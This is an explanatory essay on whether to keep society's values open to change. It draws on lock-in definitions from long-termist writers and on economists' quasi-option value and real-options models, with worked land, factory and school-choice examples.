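# Option value and irreversibility as reasons to keep human values open to change

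## What does it mean to keep values open to change?

Keeping a society's values open to change means leaving later generations able to revise what the society ultimately cares about. One argument for this comes from economists, who have shown that it can be worth delaying an irreversible step, even one that looks best today, because the delay leaves time to learn. Some philosophers who write about the long-term future argue similarly that people today might be mistaken about what is good, and so should be slow to make their present view permanent. The economic reasoning was developed for things like dams and factories, and how much of it applies to values is an open question.

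### Values and how they change

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper on AI and existential risk, defines values as "systematic preferences", meaning that a person given a choice consistently takes the option that ranks higher. This is broader than the ordinary use of the word, which often refers to moral rules about how to treat other people. Someone who regularly turns down overtime to eat with their children values family above money, whether or not they would put it that way. The paper adds that most values are implicit, in that people rely on them without being aware of it. A permanent list of today's values will therefore omit any that nobody noticed. King Midas is the stock example. He valued wealth, measured it in gold, and wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, without considering that this would include his food.

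Value change is any change in what the people or systems that shape a society ultimately care about. A change only in how they pursue those things is not a value change. A man who gives up meat on his doctor's advice still has the same goal of staying healthy. If he gives it up because he has come to care about what happens to the animals, his values have changed.

The *value drift* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and careful reasoning, defines the term as any change in the values of a person or a community, including desirable change. The *value drift* entry on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, describes the change as often going in directions nobody originally intended. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which drift is value change that better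 reasons or evidence did not cause. For example, a teacher takes a job at a bank, spends ten years among colleagues who talk about bonuses, and finds that she now cares a good deal about bonuses, though nobody persuaded her that she should.

It is harder to tell drift from learning in a real case than to define the difference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chat systems, makes this distinction in its rules for rating conversations. A user who inappropriately takes on an AI system's values counts as a case of distorted value judgment. A user who reflects on what the system wrote, works it into their own thinking and feels that the new view authentically represents their values does not count. Neither does a user whose values adjust after somebody corrects a factual mistake. These rules are sensible for raters, but they depend heavily on the user's own sense that the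 new view is theirs, and a person who has drifted far enough may well have that sense too.

Whether a value change can later be undone is a separate question. A change is open-ended if it leaves later deciders, meaning the people or systems that will hold the choice if it stays open, able to revise or reverse it. The teacher's drift was open-ended because she can still quit the bank and think again. But if a society reached a view by excellent reasoning and then made it impossible to revise, that change would not be open-ended.

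### Irreversible steps and lock-in

A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take more money, time or effort than any later decision-maker could or would spend. Most everyday cases are of the second kind. When a family sells the grandparents' orchard to a builder who puts up forty flats, a grandchild could in principle buy out every owner, knock the building down and replant, but no grandchild will.

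Lock-in is a looser notion. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could alter the world's course. On their definition, an important feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a particular time if

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and
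- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, so that far fewer possibilities have a probability that is more than trivial.

A couple has job offers in Lisbon, Montreal and Toronto. Before they choose, no one can tell what language their great-grandchildren will speak at home. Once they have settled in Toronto and raised children there, it will very probably be English, although no one has forbidden Portuguese or French. The paper's large-scale examples are human extinction and a future in which independent groups set out to colonise space in different directions and can never again coordinate.

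Finnveden and colleagues define this uncertainty as that of an extremely well-informed observer, not any particular person. The observer has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours, but still treats the weather or the exact DNA of future people as chance. A lock-in could therefore happen without anyone noticing at the time.

Their main worry is a special case, global value lock-in. It happens at a time if, before then, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values, and afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. The definition concerns only powerful actors, so everyone else's values can still vary. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. They also count a lock-in that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the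 long-run future is, such as one that holds until our descendants meet aliens after a billion years.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability, although the word suggests that change is impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is closer to that sense: the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on what somebody is able to do, and it is often unclear whose abilities should count. For example, if the people in charge have built successors who dislike the very idea of certain changes, those successors are still plainly able, in one sense, to make them.

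The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that a state can be locked in when those in power could change their views and alter society, but will instead keep shaping it the same way indefinitely. He thinks the term should cover such cases and counts them among the central ones. He calls the 2023 definition the best he knows of, but grants that it draws no sharp line, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Lock-in also doesn't have to look like stagnation. If one country came to dominate the world, its form of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but the fact that this particular country had won could still shape everything that came after. Some object that history has been in constant flux and will surely remain so. MacAskill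 responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still ends up in a slot.

The definition by probability has a drawback, which its authors admit. It counts as locked in both a rash decision to make someone's current best guess permanent and a thoughtful society that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. But someone who wants to keep values open has no reason to object to the thoughtful society, because they want to protect the ability to revise values, and unpredictability has no worth of its own. Openness in this sense is closer to Ord's idea than to the later one. MacAskill's case of rulers who could change course but never will shows that the ability alone is not enough. Values are open in the sense that matters only if later deciders could revise them and would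 do so given good enough reason.

Openness in this sense is compatible with much stability and probably requires some. A country's constitution can be very hard to overthrow and still contain a procedure for amending it. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist change from all but a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values.

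### Three courses

A society has roughly the same three options with its values as a rich woman writing her will has with her money. She can commit the money permanently to the cause she now thinks best, or leave it to trustees who can change the purpose as they learn more. If she does nothing, the estate may go to a distant relative with plans of his own.

The most direct alternative to keeping values open is to fix today's best guess, and there is a serious case for doing so. Leaving values open gives people who want to destroy what is good in present values a chance to do it. MacAskill acknowledges that it can look reckless not to lock in one's values if the alternative is a risk that fascists take over later. A fascist could reason the same way about liberals. People might also want to ensure that basic human rights will predictably hold for a very long time. Values can be fixed gradually.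 Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that first makes society stable in other respects, grows more confident of its values over hundreds of years, and ends with highly stable values without any sharp moment of decision.

In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that making today's best guesses permanent risks locking in mistakes that nobody can see yet.

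Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) favors leaving values open. It compares a society that does so to a teenager who has little idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. "Viatopia" means a state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. Its provisional list of features includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, giving people the means and the motive to reflect on their values, arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. Writers who expect AI to transform the world soon have come to similar views. One essay, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, starts from the belief that a small part of humanity will have to act decisively if people are to survive advanced AI. It concludes that those who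 act should aim for a future that is "great on its own terms", without locking in the moral opinions of humanity today or of any company, government or nation.

The remaining course is replacement, in which other people's or other beings' values take over at once and those who held the choice before lose it. Conquest has done this to many societies, and some people would welcome it from machines. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's description of "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if people then went extinct. Torres dislikes the label because it hides a larger group who also want posthumans to take over from our species but want them to be transformed human beings. After a replacement, the new holders of power would decide whether to freeze their values or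 keep revising them.

Human values have changed from one generation to the next for as long as there are records. In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson therefore argues that anyone who objects to AI systems because their values will differ from ours needs a reason that does not also condemn our descendants. One possible reason is that change between generations leaves people who can reverse it, while replacement by AI might not.

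### The argument for leaving values open

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People today may be wrong about what is valuable.
2. They, or those who come after them, can learn more about it.
3. Some choices that settle a society's values cannot be undone.
4. Later deciders will act on what they and others have learned.
5. The choice will stay available in the meantime.
6. So leaving values open is worth a price.

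Keeping values open to change means giving up some expected value now. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability; a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £50 has an expected value of £5. Suppose there are two value systems, A and B, and a future built on either is worth 100 by its own standard and 20 by the other's. If people today think A has a 60 per cent chance of being right, then permanently building on A, their best guess, has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, while permanently building on B has an expected value of 52. But there is a 40 per cent chance that B is right, in which case fixing A produces a future worth 20 instead of 100. If people could first find out which system was right, they would get 100 either way, minus whatever value they lost by waiting.

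Each premise can fail independently of the others, so each is tested separately below. The first is an appeal to moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is valuable or right rather than about the facts. MacAskill supports it with the history of utopias, in which members of every generation were confident that they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants found them obviously wrong. But descendants whose values had merely drifted would find the old utopias just as repellent, so this history shows error only if the descendants were better judges. Calling anyone wrong about values also presupposes a standard of correctness. The sum above assumed such a standard when it added points on A's scale to points on B's.

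If people cannot learn about values, waiting only causes delay, and if they can undo every mistake, they may as well act on A now and switch later. The fourth and fifth premises are predictions about politics more than claims about ethics. The people who decide later might know better but not care, or someone less scrupulous might settle the question while others are still reflecting.

Even if we grant every premise, it follows only that openness has some value. MacAskill thinks it has a lot. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a passage that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes, he writes that it would be worth spending many centuries to make sure people have really figured things out before they lock in values or spread across the stars. Whether a delay that long is reasonable depends on how much there is to gain by learning before deciding. Economists call this gain quasi-option value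 and have a way to calculate it.

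## How do economists value waiting before an irreversible choice?

Economists developed the idea of quasi-option value for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to build on a natural area if building is permanent and nobody is sure of the costs and benefits. Claude Henry analysed the same kind of choice in a paper that year. The usual method was to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and pick the option with the larger total. All three economists found that this method favours building too much, because it ignores what people might learn before their next decision.

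### The land example

Michael Hanemann put the model into a simpler notation, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) also use in *Option Value*. A landowner faces two periods, now and later. If the owner develops the land now, d₁ = 1, and if the owner preserves it, d₁ = 0. Developing it later is d₂ = 1. Development is permanent, so an owner who develops now has nothing left to decide. The benefit in the first period, B₁(d₁), is known. The benefit in the second, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), also depends on θ, which is whatever the owner doesn't yet know, such as whether a plant on the land has a medical use. The owner wants the highest expected total benefit over both periods.

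Suppose developed land yields 10 in each period. Preserved land yields 6 now and either 2 or 22 later, with equal probability. There is no discounting, so later benefits count as much as present ones.

Consider first an owner who will learn nothing about θ before the second period. Hanemann writes V∗(d₁) for the expected total in this case. Developing now gives

V∗(1) = 10 + 10 = 20.

If the owner preserves the land now, the second choice is between an average of 12 from preserving it again and 10 from developing it, so

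V∗(0) = 6 + max(12, 10) = 18.

The owner should develop.

Now suppose that the owner will find out θ before the second period. If the news is bad, the owner can develop the land then and get 10 instead of 2. If it is good, the owner goes on preserving and gets 22. With V̂ for the expected total when there is learning,

V̂(0) = 6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 22 = 22.

Developing now still gives 20, because the news arrives too late to be of use. The owner should therefore preserve. Quasi-option value is the value of preserving with learning minus the value of preserving without it:

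V̂(0) − V∗(0) = 22 − 18 = 4.

Quasi-option value is easily confused with the net benefit of preserving rather than developing, which is only 22 − 20 = 2. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) traced a published disagreement to this mistake. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative, but he had calculated the net benefit of preserving, which can be negative.

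By waiting, the owner gives up 4 in the first period, since the land yields 6 instead of 10. Giving up as much as 6 would have been reasonable, which is more than the quasi-option value of 4. Waiting is worth 22 over the two periods, so developing now is better only if it yields more than 12 in the first period, which is 6 more than the preserved land yields. Learning accounts for 4 of that difference. The other 2 arises because preserved land is worth more on average in the second period, 12 against 10.

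If the news is bad, an owner who waited ends up with 6 + 10 = 16, less than the 20 from developing at once. If the news is good, the total is 28. Waiting therefore gives a lower yield now and, half the time, a lower total, but its expected total is higher. Developing looked better only because the first calculation left out the chance to choose again with better information.

For this reason Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit if the analyst has already allowed for learning. It corrects estimates that replace uncertain outcomes with their averages. If the expected value of leaving a society's values open already includes what later deciders would do with new knowledge, adding a bonus for flexibility would count the same benefit twice.

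### When waiting has value

The gain comes from the second period. Without learning, the owner gets the larger of the two average yields, which is 12. With learning, the owner gets the larger yield in each case, 10 or 22, for an average of 16. The average of the larger yields can never be less than the larger of the average yields (an instance of Jensen's inequality), so quasi-option value is never negative.

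But the value of learning more can be zero. Suppose preserved land will yield either 11 or 13 in the second period. The average is still 12, and the owner still doesn't know which it will be, but would keep the land preserved in either case. Learning the yield is then worth nothing, and the owner should develop now, which is worth 20, rather than wait, which is worth 18. Likewise, learning more about values justifies waiting only if it could change what later decision-makers do.

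The land example also depends on development being permanent. If the owner could restore the land for free, the best plan would be to develop now and restore the land if the news was good, for an expected total of 10 + 16 = 26. Restoration usually costs something. If it costs 8, developing now and restoring after good news gives 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (22 − 8) = 22, the same as waiting. The owner should wait if restoration would cost more than 8 and develop now if it would cost less, so a step that is quite expensive to undo can still be worth taking at once.

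None of this requires the owner to dislike risk. An older, different idea in economics, also called option value, does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

Fisher and Hanemann also applied the calculation to a partly real case. In the 1970s a search found a perennial wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders hoped to use it to produce a corn that farmers would not have to replant every year. They could not have tried this if the area had already been cleared for modern crops. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion a year, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would, up to $7 billion a year. On average, the future benefits were $0.763 billion from preserving and $3.111 billion from developing.

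Even so, quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored learning would develop the land for any first-period advantage, while one who allowed for it would require an advantage of more than $0.328 billion. Several of these figures are invented, so we can learn little about Jalisco from them, but the example shows that an option that looks much worse on average can still be worth some money to keep.

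### Real options

Business economists drew a similar idea from the stock market. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that owns a site where it could build a factory has a similar right, called a real option, because it can choose when to take that costly, irreversible step. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

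Dixit and Pindyck compare a person who can act now, or wait, learn and then decide, with a person who must act now or never. The value of the option to wait is the difference between the two people's best expected totals. In the land example, the first person expects 20 from developing now or 22 from waiting, so their best total is 22. The second expects 20 from developing now or 18 from never developing, so their best total is 20. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore 22 − 20 = 2, half the quasi-option value.

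Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. The land example refutes this. Fisher wrote each person's position as the larger of two totals, one for acting now and one for waiting, and then subtracted one position from the other as if waiting were the larger total in both. In the land example, waiting is the larger total only for the person who will learn. Mensink and Requate pointed out the error in 2005, and Fisher conceded it that year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

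Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how the measures differ. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value is what waiting is worth to someone who will learn, over and above the best they could do if they had to choose now or never. To get from one to the other, Traeger uses two more quantities:

- The net present value of the project is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting. In the land example it is 20 − 18 = 2.
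- The simple option value is what it is worth to be able to act later even if no new information arrives. In the land example it is zero, because an owner who had preserved the land and learned nothing would go on preserving it.

The owner should develop now only if the net present value is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here 2 is less than 4 + 0, so the owner should wait. When the net present value is positive and waiting is better, the Dixit–Pindyck value is that sum minus the net present value, which here is 4 + 0 − 2 = 2. When developing now is better, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. For example, if developed land yielded 13 in the first period, the owner should develop now, and the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero, although the quasi-option value would still be 4.

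The simple option value is often far from zero. In an example from Dixit and Pindyck, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will change to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now is worth $600 after costs, so under the ordinary rule the firm should build. But the firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises, and that plan is worth $773 today.

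| | Land | Widget factory |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | $600 |
| Wait and learn | 22 | $773 |
| Wait without learning | 18 | $545 |
| Never act | 18 | $0 |
| Quasi-option value | 4 | $227 |
| Simple option value | 0 | $545 |
| Net present value | 2 | $600 |
| Dixit–Pindyck value | 2 | $173 |

Traeger thinks the Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use for making a decision, since the owner should wait whenever it is positive. Quasi-option value is more useful for understanding the decision, because it separates the value of learning from what the owner would gain by waiting anyway. That makes it the better measure for the argument for keeping values open to change, which depends on people learning.

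### How long to wait

Firms can usually choose when to build, and Dixit and Pindyck's main model reflects this. A firm can pay a cost I at any time for a project whose current value V rises and falls at random. The interest rate is r, and the volatility σ measures how much V typically moves in a year, in percentage terms. δ is the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that the firm misses while it waits.

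The firm should invest only when V reaches a critical value, which Dixit and Pindyck call V∗ (this has nothing to do with V∗(0) above):

V∗ = Iβ/(β − 1),

where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

The formula for V∗ follows from three conditions. First, the option must earn the same return as other assets with the same risk, which requires it to be worth A × V^β, where A is a constant. Second, at the critical value the firm must be indifferent between keeping the option and using it, so A × V∗^β = V∗ − I. Third, the value of keeping the option and the value of using it must be changing at the same rate at that point, or the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. This gives βA × V∗^(β−1) = 1. Combining the last two equations gives V∗/β = V∗ − I, which rearranges to the formula.

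If the interest rate r and the income share δ are both 4 per cent and the volatility σ is 20 per cent, then r − δ = 0, 2r/σ² = 0.08/0.04 = 2, and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. So V∗ = 2I, which means the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The ordinary rule is to invest as soon as the project is worth more than it costs. If the project costs £100 million and is now worth £150 million, investing today would bring a gain of £50 million, but the option to invest later is worth £56.25 million. The two become equal when the project's value reaches £200 million.

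The factor of two in this well-known argument for patience depends on the volatility and the cost of waiting. With a volatility of 40 per cent, the project must be worth 3.7 times its cost before the firm should invest. If the volatility stays at 20 per cent but waiting costs the firm 8 per cent of the project's value each year, the figure falls to about 1.4. If waiting costs nothing, β is 1 and there is no critical value, so the firm should never invest.

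The last result, though it looks absurd, follows from assuming that the right to invest lasts forever. A firm that might lose the right while waiting should accept a smaller expected payoff.

### Why free information cannot hurt

The landowner could not lose, on average, by learning θ, because anyone who receives news can ignore it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved this for a single person who maximises expected value. Whatever the news, the best option given that news is at least as good, by the person's own estimate, as the default, which is the option they would choose without any news. The default's average value over all the news they might receive is the same as its value before the news, because a consistent person's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. So choosing after the news is at least as good, on average, as choosing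 before it.

The proof is short, but it needs several conditions.

- The information must be free, and that includes the cost of any delay. The landowner paid 4 in the first period in order to learn, so Good's theorem alone does not show that the owner should wait.
- The person must update their probabilities consistently, by what statisticians call Bayes' rule, and expect to go on doing so. Someone who panics at bad news might do better not to hear it.
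- The person must want the same things before and after. A smoker who is trying to give up might sensibly prefer not to know which shop is open late. Uncertainty about one's future preferences breaks this condition, because it is then unclear which preferences should measure the gain.
- Learning must not change the options or what they lead to. This can easily happen when other people are involved. Suppose two neighbours know that one of their houses will flood this year, and they agree to split the repair bill because each dreads having to pay all of it. If a forecaster announces whose house it will be before they sign, the other neighbour will refuse. Both might reasonably have wished for no forecast.

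A society deciding about its values could break any of these conditions. It consists of many people who react to one another, and later decision-makers may not want what earlier ones wanted. Good's theorem therefore supports keeping values open most directly when a society behaves somewhat like one consistent person. It does not show that each group in the society would benefit from what the others learned.

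### When learning requires action

The landowner learned about θ just by waiting. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill some wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the coast of California. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. They grant that it strengthens the case for some development, but think it is less common in the cases that interested them. The main uncertainty in those cases is about the environmental costs of development or the benefits of preservation, and botanists can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down.

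In the land example, suppose the owner can find out θ only by developing some of the land. If the owner must develop all of it or none, preserving is worth 18 and developing 20, so the owner should develop. But if developing a tenth is enough to find out θ, the owner can do that first and then decide about the rest. The first period yields 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. In the second period, the owner develops everything if the news is bad, for 10, and preserves the remaining nine-tenths if it is good, for 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 22 = 20.8. The average of these is 15.4, so the expected total is 21.8, which is more than from developing everything or preserving everything.

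The best size for a trial depends on how much the owner learns from developing each additional acre. The owner should develop very little if a tiny trial reveals everything, but a larger trial may be best if there is something new to learn from each acre. Similarly, people may be unable to discover what is wrong with a set of values until somebody lives by them. That is a reason for small communities to try new ways of living, as long as the trial doesn't commit everyone else.

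### When both choices are irreversible

Preserving the land left the owner free to develop it later. Now suppose a builder offers to develop it immediately and will never return. Preserving is then as final as developing. Preserving is worth 6 + 12 = 18 and developing is worth 20, so the owner should accept the offer, however much anyone might learn afterwards.

Climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which favour opposite choices. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company that replaces its coal plants with gas ones can't get its money back, which is a reason to wait until the damage is better understood. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, credit Kolstad (1996) with identifying these two kinds. Kolstad found, as did Ulph and Ulph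 (1997), that the prospect of learning more favours caution about emissions only under certain technical assumptions about people's preferences and how the uncertainty is resolved. According to Saphores and Carr, Ulph and Ulph did not consider the money sunk in new plants, so the case for caution can fail even when that reason to wait is ignored.

Whether it is better to wait also depends on what people are uncertain about. Pindyck found that greater uncertainty about the future social cost of pollution was a reason to delay spending on cleaner equipment. Saphores and Carr instead modeled uncertainty about the future amount of the pollutant. When that uncertainty was small, they found no general rule, because the two irreversible costs had opposing effects. When it was large enough, the right policy was to cut emissions immediately. So knowing that one option is irreversible is not enough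 to determine which option is the cautious one.

### When more learning favours less caution

The irreversibility effect is the finding that people should be more reluctant to take irreversible steps when they expect to learn more. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) examined when this effect holds. He counted one source of information as better than another if everyone who used it would do at least as well as with the other, whatever their goals. He then considered how expecting better information should change what people do before they receive it.

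Epstein found that better information never makes the irreversible step more attractive in an all-or-nothing choice like the landowner's. The same is true for a planner who can turn any amount of farmland into highways but can't turn it back. The more the planner expects to learn, the less farmland they should pave now.

However, people who will soon know more about investments shouldn't always save more in the meantime, even though spending is irreversible. Epstein found that it depends on how strongly they prefer even spending over time, which he measures with a number, α. Suppose a woman has £1,000 to spend over three periods and doesn't discount the future. Her savings earn nothing between the first and second periods, but whatever she carries from the second to the third will either quadruple or lose three-quarters of its value, with equal chance. If α is ½, so that she doesn't much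 mind uneven spending, she should spend £281 in the first period if she won't learn the return before choosing how much to spend in the second, but only £262 if she will. If α is 2, she should spend more in the first period if she will learn the return, £297 rather than £289.

Better information gives her a reason to save more, so that she can use what she learns. But it also means that she will manage her money better later, so she can afford to spend more today. When α is above 1, the second effect is stronger, so she saves less.

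In Epstein's other exception, a firm must order machines before it knows its product's price but can hire workers after it has learned more. The prospect of better information may lead it to order more machines or fewer. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that this is not an exception. A small plant makes it easier for the firm to adjust its output if workers can easily do the machines' job, while a large plant does so if they can't. In both cases, the prospect of learning moves the firm towards the more flexible plant.

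They accept that the saver is a real exception. In their simulations, her reluctance to shift spending between periods caused the exception, not her dislike of risk. They consider the case rather special because people who assess investments normally just add up the benefits over time.

This reply seems fair when the investor is a firm. It is less convincing for a society, since many people would refuse to let one generation live badly so that a later one could live very well, even if the total were higher. But the exception concerns choices that people can make by degrees, such as how much to save, and doesn't apply to an all-or-nothing step that would fix a society's values permanently. If people could learn more without taking that step, and could still take it later, the prospect of learning more would never be a reason to take it sooner.

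## By whose values is the option measured?

The landowner wanted the highest total yield throughout and learned only a fact about the land. A society that keeps its values open may end up wanting something else. Whether it gained by waiting then depends on whether we measure the result by the values of the people who left the choice open or by the values of those who eventually made it.

Economists have often treated the wishes of later generations as one more fact to learn. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider an authority deciding whether to control pollution. If it does, and later generations care little about the lake or river, they can start polluting again. If it doesn't, and the damage becomes permanent, later generations who care a great deal won't be able to undo it. Treating their wishes as a fact to learn works well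 when the unknown is how many people will want to fish, but less well when people's whole idea of a good life has changed. If later people no longer care about lakes, we will know what they want, but we may not know any more about what lakes are worth.

### Three valuations of the same openness

Take the value systems A and B again. A future built on either is worth 100 by that system's standard and 20 by the other's. Suppose for now that leaving the choice open does not itself reduce the value of either future.

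| Whose values count | Fix A now | Leave values open | Gain from openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right ones, which later people will discover (60% likely to be A) | 68 | 100 | +32 |
| A only (40% chance that later people move to B) | 100 | 68 | −32 |
| Those of later people (40% chance that they prefer B) | 68 | 100 | +32 |
| Those of later people, if fixing A also makes them prefer A | 100 | 100 | 0 |

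The first row is the case of moral uncertainty. As before, fixing A is worth 68 and finding out the truth first is worth 100. The gain of 32 is a quasi-option value like the landowner's, except that the unknown is which value system is right, rather than a fact about the land.

This sum treats a point on A's scale as equal to a point on B's, for no obvious reason. Suppose that twice as much is at stake if B is right, so a B future would then be worth 200 and an A future 40. Fixing A is now worth 76 and fixing B 92, so people should fix B even though they think it less likely to be right. Learning first is worth 140, and the gain rises to 48. If only a tenth as much is at stake under B, the gain falls to 3.2. Openness therefore gains something at any exchange rate between the two scales, but the size of the gain depends on the rate chosen.

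In the second row, someone is certain of A. They see a 40 per cent chance that later people will move to B as a 40 per cent chance of disaster, so to them openness is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, against 100 for fixing A. They expect to learn nothing that matters, so each extra percentage point of probability that later people will move to B lowers the value of openness by 0.8 points.

Certainty doesn't always lead people to close off the choice. A devout couple may have no doubts about their religion and still send their children to a school where they will meet atheists, because they think faith is worth little unless a person has chosen it freely. They are still judging by their present values, which include a high regard for other people's freedom. In the example, someone certain of A should leave the choice open only if that freedom is worth at least 32 points to them.

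In the third row, value depends on what later people prefer. If people today fix the laws and institutions of A, and there is a 40 per cent chance that their successors will prefer B, the expected value is 68. If the successors can choose for themselves, it is 100. But this comparison assumes that fixing the institutions leaves the successors' preferences free to change. If fixing A also makes everyone prefer A, the value is 100 without any choice, and keeping the option open adds nothing.

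A person can care about both present and later values. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, a trait called mindset flexibility determines how a person divides weight between their current worldview and the one they expect to hold later. Suppose a supporter of A weights the two equally and could lock in A's institutions but not people's values. If later people come to prefer B, a future under either system is worth 60 to this supporter, halfway between 100 and 20. Locking in A and leaving the choice open then both have an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. A supporter who gave any more weight to later worldviews would prefer to leave the choice open.

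The question of how much weight later worldviews should get comes up even within one life. In *The Option Value of Life*, Burri (2019) uses Dixit and Pindyck's approach to argue that a person with a bleak diagnosis can have good reason to go on living, since the illness may turn out to be mild. She judges the option throughout by how good the life is for the person who lives it. But she notes that philosophers such as Jeff McMahan would also ask how close the person's psychological connection is to each later stage of their life. If we applied the same idea to generations, the descendants whose values had changed most would probably count least. Weighting them that way would lead to a view close to the second row.

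### Kreps on the value of a longer menu

Economists had a general account of why people keep options open when they are unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose in two stages. They first pick a set of options, now usually called a menu, and later pick one thing from it. In his account, a menu x is worth

V(x) = Σₛ max U(a, s), where the maximum is over the options a in x.

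Here s is a taste the person might have by the second stage, and U(a, s) is the value of option a under that taste, already weighted by the taste's probability. The value of a menu is the sum, over all possible tastes, of U(a, s) for the best option on the menu under each taste.

Suppose an eleven-year-old is choosing between a school that teaches only music, one that teaches only science, and one that teaches both. She doesn't know which subject she will love at sixteen.

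| | If she comes to love music | If she comes to love science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music school | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Science school | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| School with both | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The combined school beats both of the others only because she doesn't know her future taste. If she knew it, each school would be worth only as much as the best subject it taught, and the combined school could not beat both of the others. Kreps proved that people behave as if they used this formula if their choices among menus meet two conditions. First, they find a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Second, if adding certain options to a menu would bring them no benefit, adding the same options to a longer menu that contains the first would bring none either.

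The girl's choice of school doesn't reveal what she expects. The 6 for music could be a 60 per cent chance of something worth 10 or a 30 per cent chance of something worth 20. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that models like Kreps's can't separate how likely a future taste is from how much depends on it, and tries to solve this by letting people's choice of menu vary with outside information. The same ambiguity affects A and B, since people who want to keep values open may think B is quite likely to be right, or unlikely to be right but very important if it is.

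The model is attractive partly because it doesn't require people to be able to describe their possible future tastes. According to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001), Kreps reinterpreted the model in 1992 as an account of how people prepare for events they cannot foresee. This suits the case of values, since the best values may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

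But the formula uses U(a, s) both to determine what the later person will pick and to score that pick for the present person. The formula is therefore right only for someone who endorses every taste they might come to have. A man who used to gamble may want to book a holiday in a town with no casino. By Kreps's formula, a casino could never make the town worse for him, because he could always stay out of it. But he knows he might go in, and he doesn't count the pleasure he would get there in the town's favour.

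Dekel and colleagues extended the model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. In one version, the person can give a possible taste a negative weight. Suppose a museum visit is worth 8 to the gambler in his usual frame of mind. If his craving returned, the casino would be worth 5 to him and the museum nothing. A town with only the museum scores 8 − 0 = 8, and a town with both scores 8 − 5 = 3, so he books the town with only the museum.

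A supporter who is certain of A sees a later preference for B much as the gambler sees his craving, while someone who is unsure sees it as a possible discovery. Kreps's formula fits only the unsure person. For the certain supporter, the calculation has to separate choosing from scoring, because B's adherents will pick B, but that choice scores 20 by A's standard. The same menu of futures is worth 100 to the unsure person and 68 to the certain one, and a theory of flexibility can't settle which of them is right.

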